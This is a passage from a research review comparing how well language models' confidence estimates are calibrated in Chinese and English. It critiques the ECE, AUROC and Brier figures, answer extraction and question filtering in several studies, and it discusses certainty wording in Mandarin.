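Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two measures to the collapse in accuracy. They argue that the Brier score is low when a model has low confidence in answers that are mostly wrong, while ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin. This explains the low Brier score, but not the high ECE. Average confidence was 23.2% and accuracy was 23.1%, so if the confidences cluster around that level, as they report, ECE should be close to zero.

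They also advise against interpreting calibration figures for any language in which accuracy is at or below chance. This sound advice rules out the Chinese results for LLaMA3 and for Mistral, whose accuracy in Chinese was 16.7%.

### How the answers may have been extracted

The average confidence of 23.2% may help explain the low accuracy. The paper describes its scoring as a softmax over the four answer letters alone, but that would give the top-ranked letter a probability of at least 25%, so the reported probabilities can't have been computed that way. The paper's layer-by-layer analysis uses the whole vocabulary instead. If the benchmark scoring did too, any reply in which the top-ranked token wasn't an answer letter would have counted as wrong.

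Results in other languages support this explanation. Mistral answered only one of 1,000 Bengali questions correctly, and DeepSeek answered 11 of 1,000 Korean questions correctly. Random guessing among four letters would get about 250 right. Scores this low suggest that the models mostly produced something other than a valid letter.

LLaMA3 may instead have favoured one letter in Chinese regardless of the question, which would give an accuracy near 25% and an AUROC near 0.5, as observed. Counting which tokens it ranked first in Chinese would show which explanation is right. In either case, the model's earlier layers seem to have held information about the answers that was missing from its final output. An earlier version of *Beyond the Final Layer*, from 2025, also read the answers from layers before the last one, which raised accuracy in Chinese from 23.1% to between 47.8% and 49.9% but changed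 English accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The extraction method also matters in English. Zhou and colleagues rescored LLaMA3 on 200 questions per language in two other ways, by comparing the probabilities of the full option texts and by letting the model write its answer. English accuracy was about 40% under both methods, compared with 61.2% in the main test. English still had a lower ECE than the other languages, but the gap shrank from 0.185 to 0.069 and 0.055 under the two methods. The paper doesn't report Chinese results separately for this check.

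### Doubts about the other ECE figures

The ECE problem also affects models other than LLaMA3. When ECE and the Brier score are calculated from the same confidences, ECE² cannot exceed the Brier score. Mistral's ECE in Bengali is 0.497, so its ECE² is 0.247, but its Brier score is only 0.117. This is one of ten such violations among the 90 combinations of model and language with both figures, and accuracy is below 14% in all ten.

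One mistake that would produce such figures is averaging the gaps across bins without weighting each bin by its number of answers. When almost every answer is wrong, the gap in each bin is about equal to its average confidence. If all ten bins contain at least one answer, their confidences average about 0.5, even if nearly all the answers are in the lowest bins. Mistral's 0.497 in Bengali and DeepSeek's 0.491 in Korean are close to this. The same mistake could also produce LLaMA3's 0.419 in Chinese, because a few high-confidence answers would count as much as hundreds of low-confidence ones.

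Only a recalculation from the raw answers could confirm this. None of the Chinese figures breaks the rule outright, but the same code presumably produced them, so the AUROC and Brier columns, which don't use bins, are a safer basis for comparing the two languages. The team also varied the number of bins for LLaMA3 and Aya, and English had the lower ECE each time, but this check would not reveal a weighting error.

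### LLaMA3 on a reading test

Belebele, the reading comprehension test, gives a better comparison for LLaMA3, because the model could clearly do the task in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues used 400 questions per language. Belebele has Chinese versions in simplified and traditional characters, but the results aren't labeled by version.

| | English | Chinese, version with lower accuracy | Chinese, version with higher accuracy |
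|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.8% | 76.5% | 81.2% |
| ECE | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.244 |
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| Brier score | 0.081 | 0.252 | 0.211 |

Here the ECE and the Brier score are compatible. The square of the ECE (0.306) is 0.094, and an accuracy of 76.5% gives an outcome variance of 0.180, for a total of 0.274. The reported Brier score of 0.252 is slightly lower, as expected when confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

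LLaMA3 is therefore worse calibrated in Chinese than in English on this test, and at least part of the error is underconfidence. A model that gets 76.5% of answers right can be overconfident by at most 23.5 points, even if it gives every answer 100% confidence, so at least 7 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence. Across all the Belebele languages, LLaMA3's average confidence was about ten points below its accuracy.

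This underconfidence makes a fixed confidence threshold reject more correct answers in Chinese. The lower AUROC is a more serious problem, because lowering the threshold for Chinese would recover some of those answers but also accept more wrong ones than it would in English.

### Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek

Qwen2.5 is the only one of the six models whose figures all suggest better confidence estimates in Chinese than in English. Its ECE and Brier score are both lower in Chinese, and its AUROC is higher, at 0.853 compared with 0.782. The model was developed by Alibaba, a Chinese company, but its accuracy is hard to reconcile with the explanation that it knows Chinese well. It got 47.0% right in Chinese, compared with 54.9% in Arabic, 54.3% in Indonesian and 52.2% in Korean.

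The extraction problem could explain both the low accuracy and the high AUROC. If some Chinese replies didn't begin with a letter and received low confidence, the program would have marked them wrong, and they would be easy to tell apart from correct answers. This would raise the AUROC without the model being any better at judging what it knows. Qwen2.5's Japanese results show the same combination of low accuracy (33.1%) and high AUROC (0.800).

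It is also unclear which model produced these numbers. The 2025 version of *Beyond the Final Layer* reports identical Chinese results for Qwen2-7B, an older model, while the later version reports them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The model labelled DeepSeek is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model, R1, so its results are weak evidence about the models behind DeepSeek's chat service. R1 and models trained to imitate it normally write out their reasoning before answering, whereas this test took the probability of an answer letter immediately. The model's ECE is higher and its Brier score slightly worse in Chinese than in English. Its AUROC is slightly better in Chinese, but within the interval for English.

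Of the six models, the two from Chinese companies have the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC in Chinese. However, both are based on Qwen, so they are not independent evidence about models developed in China. Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, comes close to DeepSeek on both measures, with an ECE of 0.171 against 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.674 against 0.690. Aya does better than DeepSeek on the change in ECE from English to Chinese.

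### Does training data explain the differences?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models are better calibrated in languages that make up more of their training data. Their main evidence is a comparison of two Qwen generations. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages, and its ECE was 0.055 higher outside English than in English. Qwen3's covered 119 languages, and its ECE was only 0.016 higher. Comparing models from the same developer avoids some of the differences in design and training methods that exist between, for example, Qwen and LLaMA3.

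The comparison still leaves some differences between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Qwen3 had twice as much training text, 36 trillion tokens against 18 trillion, and Alibaba trained the two generations differently to follow instructions. If the Qwen2.5 calibration figures really came from Qwen2, the 18 trillion tokens are for the wrong model. The English ECE alone is uncertain by 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction for both models, so the difference between 0.055 and 0.016 could be chance.

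Yoruba also has a large effect on the Qwen2.5 average. The model got 2.0% of the Yoruba questions right and had an ECE of 0.470. Without Yoruba, the English advantage falls from 0.055 to 0.035. The wider language coverage did not narrow the gap in discrimination. AUROC was higher in English than in the other languages by 0.081 for Qwen2.5 and 0.089 for Qwen3.

These results don't test whether the explanation holds for Chinese. The paper reports no separate Chinese result for Qwen3, and Alibaba trained both generations on large amounts of Chinese, so Qwen3 might gain little in Chinese from 90 more languages. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of Chinese and compare their calibration on the same questions.

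The evidence from Belebele is broader but also indirect. Meta doesn't publish the language mix of LLaMA3's training data, so the study used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a substitute. Languages with a larger share tended to have a lower Brier score (a rank correlation of −0.59) and a higher AUROC (0.66). Models are usually more accurate in those languages too, and higher accuracy itself improves the Brier score.

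Chinese doesn't fit the pattern well. The paper classes it as high-resource, yet its two versions have the highest ECE of any Belebele language in which LLaMA3 answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. AUROC was about 0.70 in Chinese, compared with 0.812 in Afrikaans and 0.791 in Macedonian, which both have much less text on the web.

Later training may matter more than the amount of web text. Zhou and colleagues note that Meta's fine-tuning of LLaMA3 focused mainly on English, and Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Chinese. Writing systems may also matter. On MMMLU, LLaMA3's ECE averaged 0.163 in languages with Latin script and 0.274 in the others, though the doubts about the ECE figures also apply to these averages. Aya, which Cohere built for many languages from the start, was poorly calibrated in all of them, including English, so broad language coverage can make calibration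 more even across languages without making it good.

### Answers in the model's own words

Zhou and colleagues also tested LLaMA3 on questions without answer options, to see whether the gap between languages was specific to multiple choice. They used MKQA, a set of short factual questions, and MGSM, a set of school maths problems that the model solves step by step. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, ECE was 0.176 in English and 0.354 in the other languages on MKQA, and 0.147 and 0.301 on MGSM. Neither sample included Chinese. The geographically closest languages were Japanese and Thai, and results for them can't be treated as results for Chinese.

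The 2025 version of *Beyond the Final Layer* includes short answers in Chinese, on machine-translated questions from three English tests covering science, common sense and trivia. It derives confidence from the probability of the whole generated answer. LLaMA3's ECE rose from 0.07–0.18 in English to 0.31–0.36 in Chinese, and Mistral's rose from 0.11–0.27 to 0.34–0.39.

From English to Chinese, Qwen2-7B's ECE rose from 0.185 to 0.277 on the science questions and stayed at 0.233 on the common-sense ones. Its AUROC fell on all three tests, from 0.617 to 0.585 on science, from 0.757 to 0.572 on common sense and from 0.855 to 0.743 on trivia. This drop is the opposite of the multiple-choice result, which makes it more likely that the high AUROC there came from how the answers were extracted.

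Part of the measured rise in ECE in Chinese may come from how the answers were marked. LLaMA3's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 66.2% in English to 13.7% in Chinese, and Mistral's from 68.4% to 10.5%. Chinese has several accepted ways of writing many foreign names, so a program that compares answers with a fixed list can reject correct ones.

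## Self-checks and stated percentages in Chinese and English

Most chatbot users never see the model's option probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. Stated confidence and P(True) both depend on how the model handles a question about its own answer, so they could be worse in Chinese than in English even if the model's option probabilities are equally good in both.

### Three signals on the same translated questions

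Xue, Wang and colleagues (*MLINGCONF*, 2024; published in 2025 as *MlingConf*) asked four models the same questions in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, and Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned Llama. All four are now old, and none comes from a Chinese company.

The questions come from four English tests: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options each) and GSM8K (school maths problems). GPT-4 translated them. The team compared the five versions of each question in pairs and dropped any question with more than two mismatches among the ten pairs. This removed 38% of the TriviaQA sample but only one of the 1,319 maths problems. Linguists checked 50 Chinese translations from each test and accepted 96% to 100% of them. The remaining questions translate easily, so the results may understate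 how much worse models do on ordinary Chinese questions.

The study compares P(True) and stated confidence with a third signal, the probability of the answer's own tokens. Long answers have low joint probabilities, so the team took the geometric mean. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71

For P(True), the answer choices in the Chinese prompt were 正确 (correct) and 错误 (wrong). This avoided the mix of languages in Yeom and colleagues' test, where models given Chinese instructions had to choose between "True" and "False".

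Each cell in the table gives the average over the four tests, first for English and then for Chinese. These averages are recalculated from the individual test results because a few of those printed in the paper are slightly wrong.

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
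| GPT-3.5 | 0.269 → 0.335 | 0.232 → 0.273 | 0.191 → 0.281 | 0.650 → 0.660 | 0.710 → 0.700 | 0.706 → 0.677 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.150 → 0.327 | 0.215 → 0.324 | 0.318 → 0.356 | 0.747 → 0.709 | 0.623 → 0.658 | 0.648 → 0.585 |
| Llama-2 | 0.269 → 0.360 | 0.312 → 0.478 | 0.260 → 0.414 | 0.498 → 0.570 | 0.555 → 0.625 | 0.573 → 0.534 |
| Vicuna | 0.416 → 0.460 | 0.376 → 0.445 | 0.335 → 0.500 | 0.458 → 0.496 | 0.559 → 0.693 | 0.547 → 0.527 |

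ECE is higher in Chinese than in English for every model and every signal. Xue and colleagues conclude that calibration is best in English, while discrimination depends little on the language. Their conclusion about discrimination holds for the average of the three signals but not for each one. In Chinese, the AUROC of stated confidence is lower for all four models, while the AUROC of P(True) is higher for three of them.

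Some of the gains for P(True) are suspiciously large. For example, Llama-2's AUROC on TriviaQA rises from 0.559 in English to 0.827 in Chinese. As with Qwen2.5's option probabilities, this may only be because many of the wrong answers in Chinese were easy to spot.

### Accuracy and marking as explanations

For GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1, ECE is higher in Chinese than in English in 21 of the 24 combinations of model, test and signal. The three exceptions are all on the maths test, where both models were slightly more accurate in Chinese. This fits the hard-easy effect, since calibration gets worse in Chinese mainly on tests where accuracy falls.

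Marking could produce the same pattern. A program counted an answer in words as right if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Such a program can reject correct foreign names in Chinese, as in the trivia test in *Beyond the Final Layer*, whereas numbers look the same in both languages. From English to Chinese, the ECE of stated confidence rises by an average of 0.12 on TriviaQA and SciQ, which apparently asked for answers in words, and by an average of 0.01 on the maths and multiple-choice tests.

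That small average combines different results for the two models. GPT-3.5's ECE still rose by 0.07 on maths and 0.05 on CommonsenseQA, whereas Llama-3.1's fell by 0.07 on maths and barely changed on CommonsenseQA. Marking may therefore explain much of Llama-3.1's gap in stated confidence, but probably not all of GPT-3.5's.

The loss of discrimination is harder to explain by how the answers were marked. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC of GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell from 0.696 in English to 0.543 in Chinese, and Llama-3.1's fell from 0.624 to 0.546. With 1,152 questions, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a drop as large as GPT-3.5's. In Chinese, both models' stated percentages were little better than random at separating right answers from wrong ones on this test.

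### Does the best prompt language depend on the task?

Xue and colleagues also claim that English is the best prompt language for general questions, but that questions about a particular culture are best asked in that culture's language. They base this on LSQA, a set of 857 questions GPT-4 wrote about the society, history and geography of the UK and US, China, Japan, France and Thailand. Of these, 172 concern China. Yeom and colleagues' LSQA is a later, separate set.

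Llama-3.1 generally did better when the prompt language matched the culture in question. For confidence, this pattern was clear only in the token probabilities. According to the paper, it was weaker in P(True) and stated confidence, the signals a model produces when asked to assess its answer.

The team turned the idea into a method called native-tone prompting. The model first identifies which language's culture a question belongs to, then answers in that language. The calibration figures in this test again come from token probabilities.

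| | English prompts | Native-tone prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| ECE | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| AUROC | 0.731 | 0.773 |

English was the best single prompt language for accuracy and ECE, but another language reached an AUROC of 0.769, almost as high as native-tone prompting. Native-tone prompting answered about 15 more of the 857 questions correctly than English prompting did. Roughly four-fifths of the questions concern the culture of a language other than English, so switching languages raised accuracy on those by little more than two percentage points. Yeom and colleagues found a larger advantage for asking China-related questions in Chinese, but only after adjusting for each model's general performance in each language. A model that is weaker in Chinese overall can lose most of that advantage.

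Llama-3.1's stated confidence on maths problems was more accurate in Chinese than in English, with a lower ECE (0.429 against 0.501) and a higher AUROC (0.630 against 0.570), so English is not always best on general questions either. Both ECE figures are too high for the percentages to be reliable in either language.

### Stated confidence on questions written in Chinese

Translated questions leave out much of what people in China ask about. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2024) contains 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese, each with one fixed answer. A language model generated question-answer pairs from sources such as Wikipedia, and two people independently checked each one. The design follows SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 English questions that OpenAI released in 2024.

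The test of calibration also follows SimpleQA. The researchers prompt each model to give a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer, then check how often it is right at each level. In Chinese, every model they evaluated was right less often than its stated confidence when that confidence was above 50%. OpenAI had found its own models overconfident on the English questions too.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese SafetyQA*, repeated the test on 2,000 questions about Chinese law, policy, ethics and safety, with confidence in steps of five percentage points. The models rarely stated low confidence, whether they were right or wrong, and their accuracy was again below their stated confidence at every level above 50%. They also rarely declined to answer. OpenAI's o1-preview left 0.7% of these questions unattempted, compared with 12.2% on Chinese SimpleQA.

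Both papers tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, o1-preview and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so their results don't describe the models people use now.

The distance between the Chinese and English curves doesn't measure the effect of language, because the two sets of questions can differ in difficulty, like CMMLU and an English exam. Suppose a model behaves identically in both languages and states 90% confidence on familiar and obscure questions alike. It gets 90% of the familiar ones right and 50% of the obscure ones. If half of an English set is obscure, the model's accuracy at the 90% level is 70%. If four-fifths of a Chinese set is obscure, it is

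0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

The Chinese curve is 12 points lower, although language had no effect.

The choice of subjects also affects models differently. On questions about Chinese culture, Doubao-pro-32k, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had an F-score of 61.8, and o1-preview had 45.7. (The F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions.) On natural science, o1-preview was slightly ahead, 72.3 to 70.4. A test with more questions about Chinese culture would therefore make o1-preview look more overconfident relative to Doubao, unless o1-preview's stated confidence fell along with its accuracy.

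### How filtering for difficulty creates overconfidence

He and colleagues selected questions in a way that makes models more likely to look overconfident in any language. They removed every question that four strong models all answered correctly, about 37% of the original 10,000. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on the full set, so it gets 90 of every 100 answers right when it states 90% confidence. If the filter removes 37 of those 100 questions, all of which the model answered correctly, the model is left with 53 right answers out of 63, or 84%. The same model now looks six points overconfident at that level.

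The effect is largest for the models that did the filtering, because they had answered every discarded question correctly. GPT-4o was one of the four. It got 59.3% of the final questions right. With the discarded questions put back, its accuracy would be

0.37 + 0.63 × 0.593 = 0.74

This assumes that later quality checks, which removed about half of the remaining questions, did not favour easy or hard ones. GPT-4o would presumably also have stated higher confidence on the easy questions, but overconfident models are often close to 100% already, so its confidence may have had little room to rise. Chinese SafetyQA used the same kind of filter, with o1-preview, Qwen-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of the overconfidence in both studies therefore comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than the use of Chinese.

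Comparing models on the same Chinese questions avoids differences between question sets, although models used to filter the questions are still at a disadvantage. He and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same developer. Across four Qwen2.5 models ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, calibration improved steadily with size, and accuracy rose from 16.2% to 48.4%. The hard-easy effect predicts that smaller models will be less well calibrated, since the same questions are harder for them.

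Tan and colleagues also turned their questions into multiple-choice items and took the probability of the first answer token as the confidence. The models were much more accurate in this format, but their confidence was high in both. Tan and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, in that the model holds the right answer but needs a cue to produce it. They also take confident wrong answers as a sign of errors in the training data. However, a model could give such answers without any such errors, because it rarely states a low percentage.

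### Newer models in Marathi

Evidence on more recent models comes from Marathi, an Indian language with far less text online than Chinese. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and Marathi on 750 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles. Google Translate produced the Marathi versions, and two native speakers checked samples of them.

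Each model first estimated its chance of solving the problem, then answered it, and finally estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The table gives the ECE of the last estimate in English and the change in Marathi. A positive change means worse calibration in Marathi.

| | GPT-5.4, English ECE | GPT-5.4, change in Marathi | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, change in Marathi |
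|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.194 | −0.005 | 0.077 | +0.045 |
| Maths | 0.315 | −0.016 | 0.108 | +0.016 |
| Logic | 0.286 | +0.019 | 0.472 | +0.040 |

GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got somewhat worse on trivia, though its ECE in Marathi, 0.122, was still lower than GPT-5.4's in English. The rise of 0.045 on trivia is probably real, because the English figure has a 95% interval of ±0.024. The rise of 0.040 on logic could be chance, because the interval there is ±0.053.

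Calibration varied far more by subject than by language. Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected calibration error (ECE) was six times as high on logic puzzles as on trivia, both in English. Its estimates on the puzzles also got worse after it reasoned through the answer, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472.

These changes are smaller than those in MlingConf, where the ECE of stated confidence on TriviaQA was higher in Chinese than in English, by 0.08 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for Llama-3.1. The newer models may be more consistent across languages. But Kale also counted a Marathi answer as correct if it matched either the English or the Marathi reference, so an answer with a name in the wrong script could still be marked correct. If MlingConf had marked its Chinese answers this way, its gap might have been smaller too.

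Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions from Marathi news reports, such as where in the city of Nashik an environmental court had halted tree felling in 2022. On these questions, ECE was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.189 and 0.122 on translated trivia. Unlike the trivia, the local questions concern recent news, and people graded them by hand with partial credit, so Kale warns against attributing the whole gap to local knowledge.

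The study suggests that a recent model's stated confidence may hold up fairly well when questions are translated into Chinese. If it does so in a language with as little text as Marathi, it might also do so in Chinese. But the amount of text is an unreliable guide, since LLaMA3 was worse calibrated in Chinese than in several much smaller languages on the Belebele reading test. The result for local questions is even harder to apply to Chinese, because far more has been written in Chinese about China than in Marathi about Maharashtra, where most Marathi speakers live, and developers differ in how much of this text they train on.

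*Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) adds a little evidence from languages other than English, though again not from Chinese. Grossman and Chen asked models to rate how hard texts were to read and to state their confidence in each rating from 1 to 9. They then compared the ratings with human ones on 11 datasets in six languages. In 10 of the datasets, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with the human ratings for the quarter of texts with the highest confidence than for the quarter with the lowest, and the average difference was 0.167. Stated confidence was therefore somewhat informative in languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Russian. However, a Llama model rated the English texts and an Aya model rated the others, so a difference in average confidence between English and the other languages could come from the model rather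 than the language.

### Rating a translation into Chinese

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested whether models can tell users which words of a translation to check. They used translations from English into Chinese and four other languages by Cohere's Aya23 and Meta's Llama3-70B, in which human annotators had already marked the errors. They asked each model to rate the words of its own translation, without telling it that the translation was its own. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, they first used a program called Jieba to split the Chinese text into words.

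The table gives results for Chinese. F1 measures how well a method finds the wrong tokens. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that the method flags).

| Method | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 1 for each word | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Label for each word, from "very uncertain" to "very certain" | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
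| Token probability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random flags | – | – | 0.03 | 0.04 |

All the methods beat random flags, but none finds errors well. The ECE figures make the methods look better than they are because few tokens are wrong. If a method flags tokens at random at the true error rate, its precision, recall and F1 all equal that rate, so the F1 of the random flags implies an error rate of roughly 3% to 4% in Chinese. A method that gave every token 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.03 to 0.04, about the same as entropy's, but would find no errors.

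The numbers the models wrote were much worse calibrated than the labels. Every number was a multiple of 0.1, and nearly all of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2, but this coarseness can't explain the difference because there were only six labels. Marashian and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models are poorly calibrated when they work with numbers. Chinese was not unusual, since Llama3-70B's numbers had an ECE between 0.21 and 0.26 in all five languages. The study did not include translation into English, so it can't show whether the ratings are worse in Chinese than they would be in English.

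Llama3-70B's translation ratings, pooled over the five languages, were too low, whereas confidence on factual questions was too high. The model gave low ratings to many words that were correct. This pattern of overconfidence on hard trivia and underconfidence on easy translation is known as the hard-easy effect. A correction that lowers a model's stated confidence on Chinese questions would, if applied to translation, make its ratings of Chinese translations worse.

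Marashian and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the numbers the models wrote and their internal probabilities. In Chinese, the rank correlation between the number given for a word and the probability of its tokens was 0.17 for Aya23 and 0.18 for Llama3-70B, where 1 would mean that both put the words in the same order. The two signals may measure different things, because a token's probability also falls when several Chinese words would be equally good translations.

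## Certainty words in Mandarin and English, and how readers take them

Users can judge a model's confidence from its wording, even if they never ask for a percentage. Linguists call words that weaken a claim hedges and words that strengthen it boosters. If a model uses boosters more often in Mandarin than in English, its wrong answers will sound more certain in Mandarin. Whether those answers mislead more people depends on how Chinese readers interpret such words.

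### How the two languages mark certainty

The table shows three phrases that OpenAI's GPT-4o used when answering multiple-choice questions in Mandarin. X stands for the letter of an option. The phrases come from *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, a study in which Mandarin speakers rated how certain each one sounded.

| Phrase | Pronunciation | Literal meaning | Rating |
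|---|---|---|---|
| 它可能是 X | tā kěnéng shì X | it possibly is X | weak |
| 我猜它是 X | wǒ cāi tā shì X | I guess it is X | weak |
| 我有很大把握,它是 X | wǒ yǒu hěn dà bǎwò, tā shì X | I have very great assurance, it is X | strong |

The word 可能 covers the English "may", "might" and "possible". *The Use of Modal Auxiliaries as Hedging Devices in Chinese Research Articles* (Yang and Yap, 2025) cites an older argument that Chinese has few modal words for fine differences in probability, so one word often covers several English meanings. The paper adds that Chinese writers frequently hedge through intonation or text structure, which a count of certainty words would miss. In its small sample of 40 abstracts from Chinese journals, 可能 appeared in none of the ten engineering abstracts. More common modals, such as 会 (huì, "will") and 可以 (kěyǐ, "can" or "may"), linked claims more often than they expressed doubt.

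Most comparisons of hedging in the two languages use scientific articles. Yang (2013), in *Exploring linguistic and cultural variations in the use of hedges*, counted hedges in English articles, English articles by Chinese authors, and Chinese articles. Rathi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Mandarin speakers prefer strong wording. But a count of hedges can show at most that Chinese writers hedge less, not that they use more boosters. Hu and Cao (2011), in *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of applied linguistics articles*, compared 649 abstracts and found markedly fewer hedges in those from Chinese-language journals than in those from English-language ones.

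Two later studies counted both hedges and boosters. *Correlated metadiscourse and metacognition in writing research articles* (Gai and Wang, 2022) covers 150 economics articles. *We may conclude that* (Deng and He, 2023) covers the conclusions of 360 articles from four fields. The English figures in the table are for native speakers. The last column shows boosters as a share of hedges and boosters combined.

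| Study and language | Hedges | Boosters | Boosters as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gai and Wang, English (per 10,000 words) | 198 | 123 | 38% |
| Gai and Wang, Chinese (per 10,000 words) | 71 | 46 | 40% |
| Deng and He, English (total found) | 441 | 483 | 52% |
| Deng and He, Chinese (total found) | 57 | 163 | 74% |

Among the economics articles, those written in Chinese used fewer hedges and boosters than those written in English, but in almost the same ratio. Chinese economists writing in English used 166 hedges and 108 boosters per 10,000 words, rates much closer to those of native English speakers than to those of economists writing in Chinese. The language of the article therefore mattered more than the author's background.

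Deng and He's figures suggest a Chinese preference for strong wording, but the result depends partly on which words they counted as boosters. They included 可以, which Yang and Yap treat as a hedge, and the English words "can" and "will".

Other work complicates the contrast between cautious English and assertive Chinese. *A corpus-based comparison of stance markers in materials science research article abstracts* found that native Chinese speakers hedged more than native English speakers, mainly because they used more set phrases. *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* (2025) found that Mandarin speakers preferred hedges oriented towards the speaker, while English speakers preferred ones oriented towards the audience.

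Writers also use certainty words for purposes other than expressing probability. According to Deng and He, Chinese authors hedged mainly to show politeness and humility, and used boosters to stress that a finding agreed with common knowledge. English authors more often hedged to soften a result or draw an inference. A reader who mistakes a polite hedge for doubt will underestimate how sure the writer is.

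### Strong wording and wrong answers

In *Confidently Wrong*, an early multilingual study, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 could sound confident even in a language where most of its answers were wrong. They asked it the same 1,000 trivia questions in six languages, none of them Chinese, and had one native speaker of each language judge the answers. In English, 99% of the answers sounded confident and 83% were correct, while in Hindi all of them sounded confident and about 13% were correct.

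Models rarely use certainty words unless prompted to, so Rathi and colleagues requested them in their prompts. They started from a hand-checked Japanese translation of part of MMLU and used Google Translate to produce French, German and Mandarin versions. This gave them 7,494 parallel questions in five languages, including the English originals. They tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. All three models date from 2024, and none comes from a Chinese company.

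Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and each example ended with a comment such as "I have no doubt that it is C" or "It might be B". Half the comments expressed certainty and half expressed doubt. Their phrases were those that ten crowdworkers in each language had suggested most often. Across three sets of examples, each model gave 22,482 answers per language.

Three raters per language then scored GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7 for certainty. Scores of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong, and each phrase got the label that most raters gave it. For the Llama models, Rathi and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate the raters, and these matched the human labels 78% of the time on average.

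The table gives GPT-4o's results in the two languages.

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the questions | 81.0% | 75.8% |
| Answers that included a certainty phrase | 29.2% | 23.4% |
| Strongly worded answers, as a share of those with a phrase | 42% | 80% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of the strongly worded ones | 11.3% | 18% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of answers with a certainty phrase that were both strongly worded and wrong:

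English: 0.42 × 0.113 = 0.047

Mandarin: 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.144

So about 14 in 100 Mandarin answers were strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5 in 100 English ones. This difference comes more from the more frequent strong wording than from the higher error rate. If GPT-4o had used strong wording in only 42% of its Mandarin answers, with the same error rate, the figure would be about 8 in 100. If it had still used strong wording in 80% of them but made errors at the English rate, the figure would be 9.

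GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Mandarin could explain much of the difference in error rate. Its error rate was 5.2 percentage points higher in Mandarin than in English across all questions, and 6.7 points higher on those it answered with strong wording. In both languages, strongly worded answers were right more often than average, so the wording was somewhat informative.

The Llama models were about equally accurate whether their certainty phrases were weak, moderate or strong. Llama-3.1-70B got 44% of the Mandarin questions wrong, so its strongly worded Mandarin answers were probably wrong about that often too. Llama-3.1-8B included a certainty phrase in only 1.1% of its Mandarin answers (about 250), which is too few for a detailed comparison.

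### Two definitions of the error rate

The multiplication assumes that 11.3% and 18% are shares of the strongly worded answers. This matches the formula Rathi and colleagues give, P(incorrect | strong), but their written definition is the fraction of *all* responses that are strongly worded and wrong. Under that definition, the figures would already be 11 and 18 in 100 responses, with no multiplication needed. Strongly worded answers would then be wrong 27% of the time in English (0.113 / 0.42) and 23% in Mandarin (0.18 / 0.80), so English would have the higher error rate instead of Mandarin.

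The results fit the formula. GPT-4o got 19% of all English questions wrong, so an error rate of 27% would make its strongly worded answers less accurate than average, but they were more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B's German results also fit the formula. Its reported rate is 76.8%, and it got 77.0% of all German questions wrong. Under the definition in words, nearly every German answer would have to be strongly worded.

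### How far to trust the comparison

The figures of 5 and 14 in 100 leave out most of GPT-4o's answers, because Rathi and colleagues dropped those that lacked the requested certainty phrase (71% in English and 77% in Mandarin). Strongly worded wrong answers make up about 1.4 in 100 of all answers in English and 3.4 in Mandarin. The answers that remain may also be unusual. If GPT-4o was more likely to add a phrase when it overstated its certainty or when the question was easy, the dropped answers would show a different pattern.

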